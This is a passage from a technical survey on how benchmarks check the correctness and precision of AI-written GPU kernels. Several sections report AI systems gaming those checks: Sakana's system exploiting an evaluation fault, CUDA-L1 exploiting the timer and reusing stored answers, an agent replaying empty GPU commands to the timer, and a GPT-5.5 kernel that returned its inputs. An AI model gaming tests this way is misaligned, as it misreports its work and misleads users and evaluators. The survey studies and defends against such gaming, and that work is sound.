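For a whole matrix, the half-precision kernel passes on the positive inputs, even with a tolerance 100 times stricter, but fails on the normal inputs at either tolerance. Whether the check catches the lost precision therefore depends on the signs of the test data.

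### When lower precision is acceptable

Using half precision is ordinary engineering if the user has agreed to it and someone has checked its effect on the final result. A benchmark can make that agreement explicit. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, a British government version of the benchmark, has a setting for single precision, fp16 or bfloat16. For kernels that use low-precision arithmetic, *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) requires a set share of entries, for example 95%, to meet the normal tight bounds, rather than loosening the tolerance for every entry. Users then know what they are accepting, although the rule alone doesn't limit how wrong the other 5% can be.

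Switching to fp16 is a problem if the user supplies single-precision data, expects single-precision accuracy and isn't told about the change. Rounding to fp16 discards 13 of the 24 significant bits of every input. KernelBench's standard prompt allows this because it asks for speedups and encourages changes to the algorithm without mentioning accuracy or number formats. The PyTorch code given to the model shows the input format, but only the tolerance enforces any level of accuracy.

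According to its documentation, PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across backends, which may add numbers in a different order or with different precision. A kernel that reorders a single-precision sum therefore does what PyTorch itself may do, and its error stays near the level the format allows. The half-precision kernel's error is hundreds of times larger. This loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the extra speed comes from using a shorter format, and users can decide whether the speed is worth it.

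### Sakana's corrected speedups

Some of the largest speedups of 2025 had causes other than lower precision. In February, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which translates PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then improves them through evolutionary search. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025), but outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm this.

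Sakana then apologized and said that the system had found a fault in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared this to marking one's own homework. According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said that preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10% to 100%, or kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast.

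This was metric gaming rather than a trade of accuracy for speed, because the affected kernels had not done the work that the benchmark was supposed to time. A stricter tolerance would not have helped where the check never ran.

In September, a Sakana team published a more careful study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their revised system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 on KernelBench's 200 Level 1 and Level 2 tasks. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded the 88 tasks they listed as compromised.

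In nine of the excluded tasks, every correct output lay between −0.01 and 0.01, so at the original tolerance a kernel could pass by returning only zeros. In others, the output barely changed with the input. The most common fault, which a language model identified in 74 of the 88 tasks, was wasteful reference code. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, whose entries off the diagonal are all 0. The PyTorch reference builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies by all the zeros. Sakana's kernel instead scales each row and runs 51 times faster.

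That kernel loses no accuracy, and the speedup is real for anyone who runs the wasteful version. But the speedup is weak evidence of how well the system writes kernels, since an experienced PyTorch programmer would never have built the full matrix. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore comes from removing some real gains along with the false ones, so it doesn't measure how much of the speedup came from cheating.

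Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels on several input shapes and starting conditions. On this benchmark, the best kernels for running a network were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed on shapes other than the one used in the search, while those for a more complex block of a network kept their advantage.

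To save GPU time, the team had language models screen kernels before running them. After tuning on sets of 30 kernels, the models' judgments were correct 82% of the time for compilation and 80% for memory access, but only 73% for numerical correctness. Numerical errors are hard to see in source code, as was the case when compilers deleted Kahan's correction.

The faulty kernels remained a problem for later research. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, it started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel in the archive and moved to the next fastest until one passed a review for gaming.

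### Version 0.1

KernelBench's developers repaired many of these tasks later in 2025. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had removed 43 of the original 250 from its own tests because of faults such as outputs too close to 0. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the developers changed the scaling or order of operations so that outputs vary with the input and are large enough for a meaningful check, and they replaced a task only when they could not fix it.

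They also made most of the problems larger. Dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds, so the time needed to launch a kernel could hide differences in how fast the kernels themselves ran. The target in version 0.1 is 1 to 15 milliseconds per task. The runtime of one simple operation rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

Users can now draw test inputs from several distributions, including strictly positive ones and ones with more extreme values, but the default is still the normal distribution.

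The developers also recommend comparing run times with the hardware's physical limits. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 GPU performs at most about 990 trillion per second in bfloat16, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish sooner has not done all the work. This test can expose metric gaming, but it doesn't detect a loss of accuracy. A kernel that uses bfloat16 in place of single precision can take longer than the bfloat16 minimum and still run much faster than one that computes in single precision throughout.

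The single-precision tolerance is now stricter. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) gives it as 0.0001, while the tolerance for 16-bit formats is still 0.01. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) cites the function that sets these values in a March 2026 version of the code.

The stricter tolerance does not solve the problem of small outputs. One task applies softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers per row, the average share is about 0.0000025, which is 40 times smaller than the single-precision tolerance and 4,000 times smaller than the 16-bit one. Longer rows make the shares even smaller. Two kernels in the 2026 study skipped the work on tasks like this and passed. Both came from ordinary sampling, with no training that rewarded speed.

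### Training models on speed: CUDA-L1 and Kevin

Sakana's search left its language models unchanged. Other groups used the benchmark to train models through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kind of output that earned high rewards. A fault in the benchmark can then affect every kernel the model writes.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for the speedup of its correct kernels. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 programs exploited a fault in how the benchmark measured time, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18. The team fixed the timer, used another model to look for cheating whenever the reward jumped, and capped the reward for unusually large speedups. They then reported an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. A few extreme results, including one speedup of 120, raised the average well above the median, which better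 describes a typical task.

Li and colleagues considered five random inputs too few and used 1,000. More inputs help catch rare failures, since a kernel that fails on 1% of inputs has almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests. But some of the early programs returned stored answers from previous inputs, and in a few cases the old answer was close enough to the new one to pass. This metric gaming succeeded because the check allowed a tolerance, although the prompt required the output to match the reference "exactly".

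Kevin, a model trained by researchers at Stanford and the company Cognition AI, learned to revise its kernels over several rounds of feedback. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave each correct kernel a score of

0.3 + (PyTorch's run time / the kernel's run time)

and each incorrect one 0. They trained Kevin on 180 KernelBench tasks and tested it on 100 others. For each test task, the model made 16 attempts, with eight rounds of revision in each.

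| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct kernel, best of 16 attempts | 56% | 82% |
| Correct attempts, average | 11% | 46% |
| Speedup, best of 16 attempts | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| Speedup, average over attempts | 0.08 | 0.40 |

A failed task counts as a speedup of 0, which lowers the figures in the last two rows. Kevin became much better at producing kernels that pass, but even its best attempts were only 10% faster than PyTorch on average. Baronio and colleagues caution that the speedups apply only to the tested input sizes on one type of GPU.

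In early experiments, weaker models earned rewards by copying the PyTorch code or calling it from inside their answer. Stronger ones sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the computationally heavy one to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues started from a more capable model, which could earn rewards without these shortcuts, and gave a score of 0 to any answer that contained PyTorch's own operations. This check ensures that Kevin writes the kernel itself, but a CUDA kernel that rounds its inputs to half precision would still pass.

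Under Kevin's scoring rule, a correct kernel as fast as PyTorch earns 1.3 points. If switching to half precision doubles its speed and it still passes, it earns 2.3. Accuracy beyond the tolerance earns nothing, so, as in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the rule rewards giving up accuracy for speed, down to the minimum the tolerance allows. The published pass rates and speedups cannot show how often a trained model did this, because they don't include the size of the errors.

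### How loose should the tolerance be?

People usually defend loose tolerances by saying that neural networks don't need precise arithmetic. Many networks run in bfloat16, and some use 8-bit formats. In one common 8-bit format, rounding a number can change it by about 6%. In a PyTorch forum thread, *fp8 acceptable accuracy threshold*, an engineer questioned a test that allowed relative errors of 5%, then reported after an internal discussion that this was "perfectly normal" for 8-bit numbers. If the next layer rounds its inputs that coarsely, most of the precision in a seven-digit result from the previous layer is lost.

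A strict tolerance also rejects good kernels. The example task in the KernelBench paper multiplies matrices using dot products of 131,072 terms. A correct single-precision loop would typically have an error of about 0.002 per entry. With a tolerance of 0.0001, about one entry in 25 would fail, mostly those close to 0. With a tolerance of 0.01, the kernel would almost certainly pass.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) measured the effect with GPT-5.5, a far stronger model than those of early 2025. On Level 1, tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduced the share of its kernels counted as correct from 99% to 83%. The paper attributes this drop mainly to kernels that add numbers in a different but valid order. The average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25, but only because the stricter check removed slower kernels from the average. A tolerance that is too strict can therefore make a model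 look both less accurate and faster than it is.

Some researchers still found 0.01 too loose. *The FM Agent* tightened it to 0.0001 to match the demands of production use. In a blog post on PyTorch's tolerance formula, drisspg (2025) starts from the largest error that a single rounding can cause. A relative tolerance of 0.01 is about 2.6 times that error for bfloat16, but about 170,000 times that error for single precision. Long sums need a looser tolerance than a single rounding does, though rarely one that loose.

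Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, collected error measurements from more than 8,000 test results and calculated the tolerance a correct version of each kernel would need. In the most extreme case, an fp16 kernel for attention (a central operation in language models), the existing absolute tolerance was 2,184 times too loose. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times too loose.

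The argument that networks tolerate low precision is also weaker for sums than for stored numbers. Rounding each input to bfloat16 produces small errors that partly cancel. Keeping the running total in bfloat16 is much worse, because the total can stop growing once new terms are too small to change it. Well-written kernels therefore store inputs in 16 bits but add them in single precision. An optimizer might drop this precaution to save time or memory.

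*MKEvolve* (2026) tested whether a tolerance could catch this mistake. The researchers planted mistakes in bfloat16 programs made of several operations, including running totals in the wrong format, and checked only the final output. Every fixed tolerance they tried either rejected correct programs or missed some of the planted mistakes. They had more success when they checked the result after each operation and based each tolerance on the errors of 20 correct runs, because the normal rounding error of one operation then couldn't hide a mistake in another.

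Kernels can also fail when values exceed the range of their number format. The largest number in fp16 is 65,504, so a kernel that converts its inputs to fp16 turns 70,000 into infinity. PyTorch's documentation gives a similar example in single precision, where the computed length of a vector with two entries of 10²⁰ is infinity, although the correct answer, about 1.41 × 10²⁰, fits the format. Normally distributed test inputs with standard deviation 1 never come near these sizes, and a tighter tolerance can't reveal a failure that the test inputs never cause. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) concludes that the standard check falls short mainly because of what it tests, and only secondarily because of its threshold.

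## Stricter checks on GPU kernels, 2026

In 2026 several groups built stricter checks than KernelBench's, and some ran them on kernels that had already passed. Most of the faults they found were wrong computations. Lost precision proved harder to catch, partly because detecting it requires first establishing how much precision the task needs.

### Nine planted faults

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* tests whether a stricter checker can separate correct kernels from faulty ones, using 24 kernels whose correctness is known in advance. Fifteen are correct, and nine contain a deliberate fault modeled on mistakes that language models make. The kernels cover common neural network operations. Some are written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels, and others are stand-ins that run on a CPU.

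For each test, the checker picks sizes from a list that mixes ordinary values with awkward ones, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. It fills the inputs with random numbers and runs the kernel in single or half precision. It then computes the same operation in double precision, rounds the result to the kernel's format, and compares it with the kernel's output. Each combination of operation and format has its own absolute tolerance and 30 tests, for a total of about 1,440 tests.

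The checker flagged all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After one more kernel of each kind was added, it gave the same verdicts on five different GPUs.

| Operation | Planted fault | Tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | Factor of 1/2 missing | 29 of 30 |
| SiLU | Uses 2x where the formula has x | 29 of 30 |
| RMSNorm | Square root missing | 30 of 30 |
| L2 norm | Square root missing | 30 of 30 |
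| Leaky ReLU | Slope of 0.1 instead of 0.01 | 30 of 30 |
| Softmax, Triton version | Padding of 0 instead of −∞ | 13 of 30 |
| Softmax, stand-in | Padding leaks into the result | 10 of 30 |
| Matrix multiplication | Each step overwrites the running total | All with more than one term per sum |
| Attention | Scaling by 1/√D missing | All with D of at least 8 |

The Triton softmax fault depends on row length. Softmax replaces each number x in a row by eˣ, then divides by the sum of the row. A GPU kernel typically loads a row into a block whose length is a power of two and fills the spare places with padding. Padding with −∞ adds e^(−∞) = 0 to the sum, but the faulty kernel pads with 0, which adds e⁰ = 1 for each spare place. For the row (0, 0, 0) in a block of four, the correct outputs are 1/3 each, but the faulty kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 numbers needs no padding, so the fault doesn't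 affect it. The faulty kernel passed all ten tests with regular sizes but failed six of the ten with awkward sizes.

The paper lists all nine faulty kernels as passing an ordinary check with one fixed shape. That is plausible for RMSNorm, which divides a row by the square root of its mean square. On standard normal inputs the mean square is close to 1, so leaving out the square root changes little. It is less plausible for GELU, because the faulty kernel returns 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1, and even KernelBench's original tolerance would have allowed a difference of only about 0.02. The study therefore doesn't show that KernelBench would accept all nine.

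Because the faults were planted, the correct verdicts are known, and the experiment can measure both missed faults and false alarms. But with only nine faults, a checker that catches just 72% of such faults would still catch all nine about one time in twenty. A person chose the faults, so the experiment also can't show how often real models make them. All nine make the kernel compute a different formula, and none uses the correct formula in a number format with too little precision. Catching them is therefore little evidence that the checker would notice a loss of accuracy.

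The choice of test inputs affects both how many faulty results a checker catches and how many correct ones it rejects. In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, Sarkar (2026) compared seven ways of choosing inputs on the enlarged set of 26 kernels. Using only awkward sizes caught 78% of the faulty results with no false alarms. Extreme values raised this to 99%, but the checker also rejected 94% of the results from correct kernels. The extreme values included infinities and NaNs, and the checker treated any NaN in the output as an error, even where the operation should produce one.

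### Faults in kernels that had already passed

*The Correctness Illusion* did not test kernels from existing benchmarks, but suggests this as a natural extension. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) tested such kernels with a different method in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*. They took 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's 2025 archive, all written for KernelBench's Level 2 tasks and marked correct by the benchmark's usual test, and found that at least 600 (8.6%) were faulty.

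One of these kernels was supposed to add up a column of 64 numbers and apply GELU to the sum, but its loop stopped one step early, so it added only 32 of them. GELU returns almost 0 for any strongly negative number, and with KernelBench's inputs even the half sums were strongly negative. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the half sum never rose above −3.7, and the kernel's output never differed from the correct one by more than 0.0005, which was within the tolerance of 0.01. The kernel would therefore have kept passing more tests of the same kind.

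The researchers' tool, Dirigo, compares formulas instead of relying on sample inputs. It picks one entry of the output and traces back every input that affects it, which gives one formula from the PyTorch program and one from the kernel. An automated solver then looks for input values that make the formulas differ, and Dirigo confirms any difference by running both programs on those values. Checking a few entries is usually enough, because a faulty kernel tends to get almost every entry wrong. Of the 226 faults that Dirigo found by comparing formulas, 218 showed up in the first entry it checked.

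The other 374 kernels broke the rules of GPU programming. In many of them, one group of threads could read shared memory before another had finished writing to it. Such a kernel can give the right answer in every test and still give a wrong one later, when the timing changes.

Dirigo gave no result for 3,047 kernels, because it ran out of time or didn't support features they used, so the true number of faults is probably higher. However, the archive contains many near-copies, and the 600 faulty kernels come from 68 tasks. Some faults appear only with unusual inputs, which a particular user may never supply.

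Newer models write kernels that exploit the test inputs more directly. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a GPT-5.5 kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so the kernel simply returned any input that had the shape used in the test, for an apparent 374-fold speedup. To catch such kernels, the benchmark repeats each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. It keeps the shapes fixed because writing a kernel for one known shape is a legitimate way to make it faster. A kernel with the softmax padding fault could therefore still pass if the test's rows needed no padding. This is a fault only if the user was promised a kernel that also handles rows that need padding.

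The benchmark also measures memory use, which the original score left out. A fast kernel is useless for running a large model if it exhausts the GPU's memory. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more GPU memory at their peak than PyTorch did.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, audited six of the checkers. They labeled 716 kernels by whether the output was right, whether the kernel did the work itself when the task required that, and whether the timer covered all the work. Depending on the checker, 52% to 67% of the accepted kernels that the audit could label broke at least one requirement. The collection includes kernels built to be faulty, so these are not typical failure rates. The checkers also rejected 5% to 12% of the good kernels.

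Li and colleagues' stricter audit left more tasks without a kernel than the six existing checkers did. When they used it to choose kernels for 232 tasks, only 62 tasks (27%) had one that passed, and at most two of those 62 kernels were unsafe. The existing checkers supplied kernels for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of those kernels were unsafe.

### Speed from a shorter format

*KernelBench-Verified* also changed the PyTorch baseline used to measure speedup. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply single-precision matrices in a mode called TF32, which rounds each input to 11 significant bits before multiplying and then adds the products in single precision. The original benchmark timed PyTorch with this mode off, so a kernel that used TF32 had a speed advantage that came from lower precision. With TF32 also on for PyTorch and the extra tests added, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43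 to 0.88. On Level 2, the change of mode accounted for nearly all of the drop.

This makes the speed comparison fairer but does not restore the digits lost by using TF32, which has the same unit roundoff as half precision. *KernelBench-Verified* treats the loss as negligible for neural networks and uses a tolerance of 0.001, so kernels with this loss pass.

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) examined five AI-written matrix multiplication kernels in Triton. All five passed at a tolerance of 0.001 but failed at 0.0001, KernelBench's tolerance for single precision. Triton's multiplication command defaults to TF32, a less precise format. When the researchers added the setting for full single precision and changed nothing else, all five passed at 0.0001, but that setting makes multiplication much slower. TF32 causes both the speed and the loss of accuracy,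 so the kernels can't keep that speed without the loss. Martínez and Sorensen consider both versions defensible because the task didn't specify a precision.

### Deriving a tolerance from an error bound

Once the required precision is settled, a checker can calculate its tolerance instead of guessing. For a matrix product whose entries are sums of K terms, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Decide which format the kernel may add in, and look up its unit roundoff u.
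2. Count r, the largest number of roundings that any one term goes through. A plain loop has r = K: one for the multiplication and up to K − 1 for the additions.
3. For each output entry, compute S = |aᵢ₁||b₁ⱼ| + … + |aᵢK||bKⱼ|. The checker gets this for all entries at once by removing the minus signs from both matrices and multiplying them.
4. Allow a difference of r u S from a double-precision reference.

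If the kernel may also round its inputs to a shorter format with unit roundoff v, the tolerance grows by 2vS, because each term contains two inputs. This is a componentwise error bound, so each entry's tolerance depends on the size of its terms. It is generous when large terms cancel to give a result near 0, and strict when the terms are small. The check would also reject some kernels based on Strassen's method, which by Miller's theorem can't satisfy such a bound.

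The weakness is that worst cases are rare. In the earlier example of a dot product of 4,096 terms with standard normal inputs, S is about 2,600. Rounding the inputs to half precision raised the typical error from 0.00007 to 0.019, which the check ought to catch if the task calls for single precision.

| How the tolerance counts roundings | r | Tolerance | Outputs rejected with half-precision inputs |
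|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for a plain loop | 4,096 | 0.64 | Practically none |
| Typical growth, √K | 64 | 0.010 | About 60% |
| Worst case for adding in pairs | 13 | 0.0020 | About 92% |

The tolerance in the first row never rejects a correct single-precision loop, but it is no better at detecting half-precision inputs than KernelBench's original tolerance. The second is based on rounding errors partly cancelling, as they usually do. The third is the error bound guaranteed by a better summation method. A plain loop's error is normally well below this bound, but could exceed it on unlucky data.

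Most 2026 checkers instead base the tolerance on measured errors. Sarkar ran a correct version of each kernel many times and set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the largest errors. For softmax in half precision, this lowered the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.000023. Given a row of 1,025 zeros in a block of 2,048, softmax should return 0.00098 for each element, but the kernel with the padding fault returns half that, 0.00049. Only the new tolerance is tight enough to reject this answer. Across seven faulty kernels, the new tolerances raised the share of test results flagged from 73% to 82%, but they also produced 20 false alarms in 1,882 tests of correct kernels.

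For each test input, KernelAudit compares PyTorch's single-precision and double-precision results, finds the difference that 99% of the entries stay below, and sets the tolerance at four times that difference. If this would require a relative tolerance above 0.001, it gives no verdict. Li and colleagues stress that the tolerance is "not a statistical error bound". It is fitted to the inputs it was measured on. A tolerance derived mathematically would hold for any input, but it may be too loose to catch any errors. A checker could compute both tolerances and investigate kernels whose errors fall between them.

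### Kernels for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Precision is hardest to get right when the task itself requires very short number formats. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of generating Triton kernels on 176 tasks. Six of the tasks involve quantization, which stores numbers as small integers with a scale factor. The kernel has to choose the scale, round the numbers and convert the result back. All 30 attempts at these tasks failed, although many of the programs compiled. The tests allowed relative errors of 5% to 10%, so fine rounding effects can't explain the failures. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstood the tasks' numerical rules.

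The tests include a second set of inputs in which about one number in a thousand is 50 times larger than normal. Quantization is sensitive to such outliers. An 8-bit integer can represent about 127 steps on either side of zero. If the largest number in a matrix is 4, each step is about 0.03. A single outlier of 200 increases the step size to about 1.6, and every number between about -0.8 and 0.8 rounds to 0. A kernel that uses one scale for the whole matrix can do well on normal inputs and lose most of the information in inputs with outliers.

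One of the failed kernels also suggests that the planted faults are realistic. It was supposed to average eˣ over a set of numbers, but it padded the data with zeros before taking the exponential, so each added zero contributed 1 to the sum. This is the same mistake as the softmax fault, but a language model made it without being asked to.

Later models did better on similar work. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), kernels for four operations with 8-bit or other scaled formats passed on between 22% and 57% of the tested shapes, averaged over six models. Every model passed on all shapes for the nine easiest operations. The tasks differ from those in KernelBenchX, so the figures don't measure progress directly, but 8-bit and other scaled formats were still among the hardest cases in July 2026.

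### SOL-ExecBench

NVIDIA's benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), contains 235 problems for the company's B200 GPU, selected from 7,400 pieces of computation extracted from 124 AI models. The problems include 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit computations, and 46 come from the backward pass used in training. Most have about 16 test cases with different shapes, so a kernel that works for only one shape fails.

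The score compares a kernel with the hardware's limits. "SOL" stands for speed of light, NVIDIA's name for the shortest run time that the hardware allows. A kernel must perform a certain number of operations and move a certain number of bytes. Dividing each by the GPU's peak rate gives two minimum times, and the longer one is the limit, T_SOL. If T_b is the run time of an optimized baseline and T_k that of the new kernel, the score is

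S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

If the hardware limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that takes 50 scores 1. An incorrect kernel scores 0. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its closeness to the limit. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware limit.

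While agents were optimizing the problems, the safeguards flagged 14.5% of their submissions for gaming. In one case, the agent's code did the real work during the correctness check and recorded an empty sequence of GPU commands, which the timer then replayed. The benchmark now does the following:

- It runs each submission in its own process, with the GPU's clock speed fixed.
- It copies the inputs and changes their memory addresses between runs, so that a kernel can't look up a stored answer.
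- It checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions, and looks for work hidden in other threads.
- It rejects outputs that are all zeros when the correct answer isn't.
- A language model reads every submission, and people review those that may become new baselines.

A run time below T_SOL also prompts a review of both the kernel and the calculated limit.

The exploits that Lin and colleagues list include computing in half precision and converting the result back to single precision, which loses accuracy. They tighten the tolerances rather than ban lower precision, since some problems don't need all the digits. For 16-bit and single-precision problems, they run the reference repeatedly on random inputs to find the absolute tolerance it needs, then add 25%. This leaves much less room for error in single-precision work than a tolerance of 0.01 did. But accuracy is still pass or fail, so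 the incentive to use up the tolerance remains.

### Repairs that give up speed

When correctness is the only goal, speed goes unmeasured. In *CUDA Beaver*, Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 213 broken GPU programs to repair, with up to five attempts at each program. A model can fix a complicated kernel by finding the mistake, or it can replace the kernel with a simple, slow one that passes the tests. The researchers call this kind of replacement "repair by degeneration".

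They varied how fast a repaired program had to be. With no speed requirement, GPT-5.4 repaired 55.5% of the programs. When a repair also had to run 1.5 times as fast as a reference version, the figure fell to 15.5%. That drop overstates the problem, because a sound repair of a mediocre kernel would fail the stricter requirement too. The repairs that succeeded only after a failed first attempt are more telling. About a third of them were slower than the reference, and the share ranged from 9% to 56% across models.

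KernelBenchX shows a similar pattern in a system called GEAK, which revises its kernels after each round of tests. Over three rounds, the share of correct kernels rose from 18% to 31%, while the average speedup of the correct ones fell from 1.58 to 1.44. Much of the fall came from adding newly repaired kernels to the average. One of them passed its tests but ran at less than a tenth of PyTorch's speed. The feedback described exactly what was wrong with an incorrect kernel but offered little help in making a correct one faster.

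### What a proof covers

Martínez and Sorensen argue that testing can never be enough, because a kernel can contain code that misbehaves only on particular hidden values. KernelBench's softmax task shows how little a test may check. With inputs between 0 and 1, each eˣ lies between 1 and e, so no output in a row of 393,216 can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007. This is so far below the test's tolerance that a kernel that writes only zeros is certain to pass. A kernel that skipped half of the outputs also passed, as did another that stored every value one place too far to the right.

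Formal verification replaces the test with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. The researchers used Kuiper, a language in which a GPU program includes a specification of what it should compute and the steps of a proof. For matrix multiplication, the specification is that each output entry equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in its row and column. The proof shows that the running total is correct at every step of the loop. The total is 0 before the first step, and if it equals the sum of the first l products before a step, it equals the sum of the first l + 1 afterwards. When the loop ends, the total is therefore the whole sum. The checker also confirms that no thread reads or writes outside its arrays and that no two threads interfere.

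Under human direction, coding agents running Claude models wrote verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks. The proofs cover every input, so neither the zeros nor the misplaced values could pass. The proofs still depend on a correct statement of the task and on a sound proof checker and compiler. The agents also left a few technical steps about memory permissions unproved. The kernels are slower than hand-tuned ones. Early on, some agents submitted wrappers that only called PyTorch, until the researchers banned this.

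For simple operations such as ReLU or finding a maximum, the proof establishes the exact floating-point result. There are 14 such tasks according to the paper's text, but 22 according to its detailed list. For all the others, including every matrix multiplication, convolution and softmax, the proof treats the numbers as exact real numbers. It shows that the kernel's output approximates the true answer, written "≈", with no limit on the difference between them.

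Kuiper and Dirigo treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, so their checks miss rounding error. One task multiplies a matrix by a vector, and each output is a sum of 1,048,576 terms. Kuiper's plain loop differed from PyTorch by as much as 53.5 and failed KernelBench's test. A version using Kahan's summation method, which corrects for rounding error, differed by at most about 0.03 and passed. Both versions satisfy the same formal statement because they compute the same sum in exact arithmetic. Dirigo would also fail to detect the difference if an optimizer deleted Kahan's correction.

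The gap exists because the proof's rules don't track error. If x ≈ r and y ≈ s, the rules allow the inference that the computed x + y ≈ r + s, and this step can be repeated any number of times. Under rules of this kind, the 0 that a computer returns for (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ counts as an approximation of 1.

A proof about rounding would need numbers in place of the "≈". If x is within ε₁ of r, and y is within ε₂ of s, then the computed sum is within

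ε₁ + ε₂ + u|x + y|

of r + s. Martínez and Sorensen leave such error limits to future research. They would be useful even where the resulting bound is too loose for a test. In the sum of 4,096 terms, a worst-case tolerance of 0.64 let the kernel with half-precision inputs pass, because its actual error was only 0.019. A proof has to work from the code's guarantee, and rounding the inputs raises that guarantee from 0.64 to about 3.2. If the formal statement required an error of at most 0.64, this method could prove it for the single-precision kernel but not for the one that had switched formats.

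## Optimizing whole programs: robustness, maintainability and security, 2025 to 2026

Most software has no error theorems like those for matrix multiplication. To find out whether speed optimization makes a program less robust, secure or maintainable, researchers have to run extra tests, read the rewritten code or count warnings from analysis tools.

### Speeding up real libraries

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 498 optimization tasks from nine Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas and SciPy. The tasks were selected from 96,457 pull requests (proposed code changes) by keeping those in which an expert had made existing code measurably faster without changing its tests. The agent receives the library as it was before the expert's change, along with a short, slow program called the workload. It may edit the library in any way, but the library must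 still pass the existing tests that exercise the code the expert changed. These tests average about 54,000 per task, and the agent has to work out which ones they are.

The metric is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made the workload five times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 0.24. A patch (a set of edits) that fails a test counts as no speedup at all. These are the results for five of the 15 models:

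| Model | Overall score | Failed tests | Slower than before | Faster, but not than the expert | Faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 14% | 3% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.024 | 35% | 11% | 33% | 21% |

The overall score looks far worse than the last column because it is a harmonic mean, which small ratios dominate. If half of an agent's ratios are 2 and the other half are 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.19, although the agent beat the expert on half the tasks. Ma and colleagues set a floor of 0.001 for each ratio, but an agent that matched the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and hit the floor on the other would still score only 0.33. The best score of 0.225 therefore means that agents did very badly on some tasks,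 mostly those where the expert had found a huge speedup. It doesn't mean that a typical patch achieved a quarter of the expert's speedup.

*PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) included somewhat newer models. It contains 1,854 smaller tasks in six programming languages, each with a slow version and an expert's fast version. GPT-5.4 wrote a correct program for 71% of the tasks and a correct program faster than the slow version for 67%. GPT-5 matched or beat the expert most often, on 61.6% of the tasks where a comparison was possible. Because of that restriction, Kimi K2.6 could reach 52% on the same measure although only 4% of its programs were correct.

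On PerfCodeBench, GPT-5.4's programs were correct on 82% of the CPU tasks but only 2% of the GPU tasks. The best model listed for GPU tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 18%. These low figures may partly reflect how PerfCodeBench sets up its GPU tasks, since GPT-5.5 wrote correct kernels for most of KernelBench's single operations. Both benchmarks predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they probably understate what current systems can do.

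PerfCodeBench scores only correctness and speed. Ma and colleagues went further and read the patches.

### Code that fits the test workload

Many of the agents' patches relied on details of the workload, such as the shapes of its arrays, their data types or the structure of their labels. A small change to the input would have removed the patches' speed advantage or made them give wrong results.

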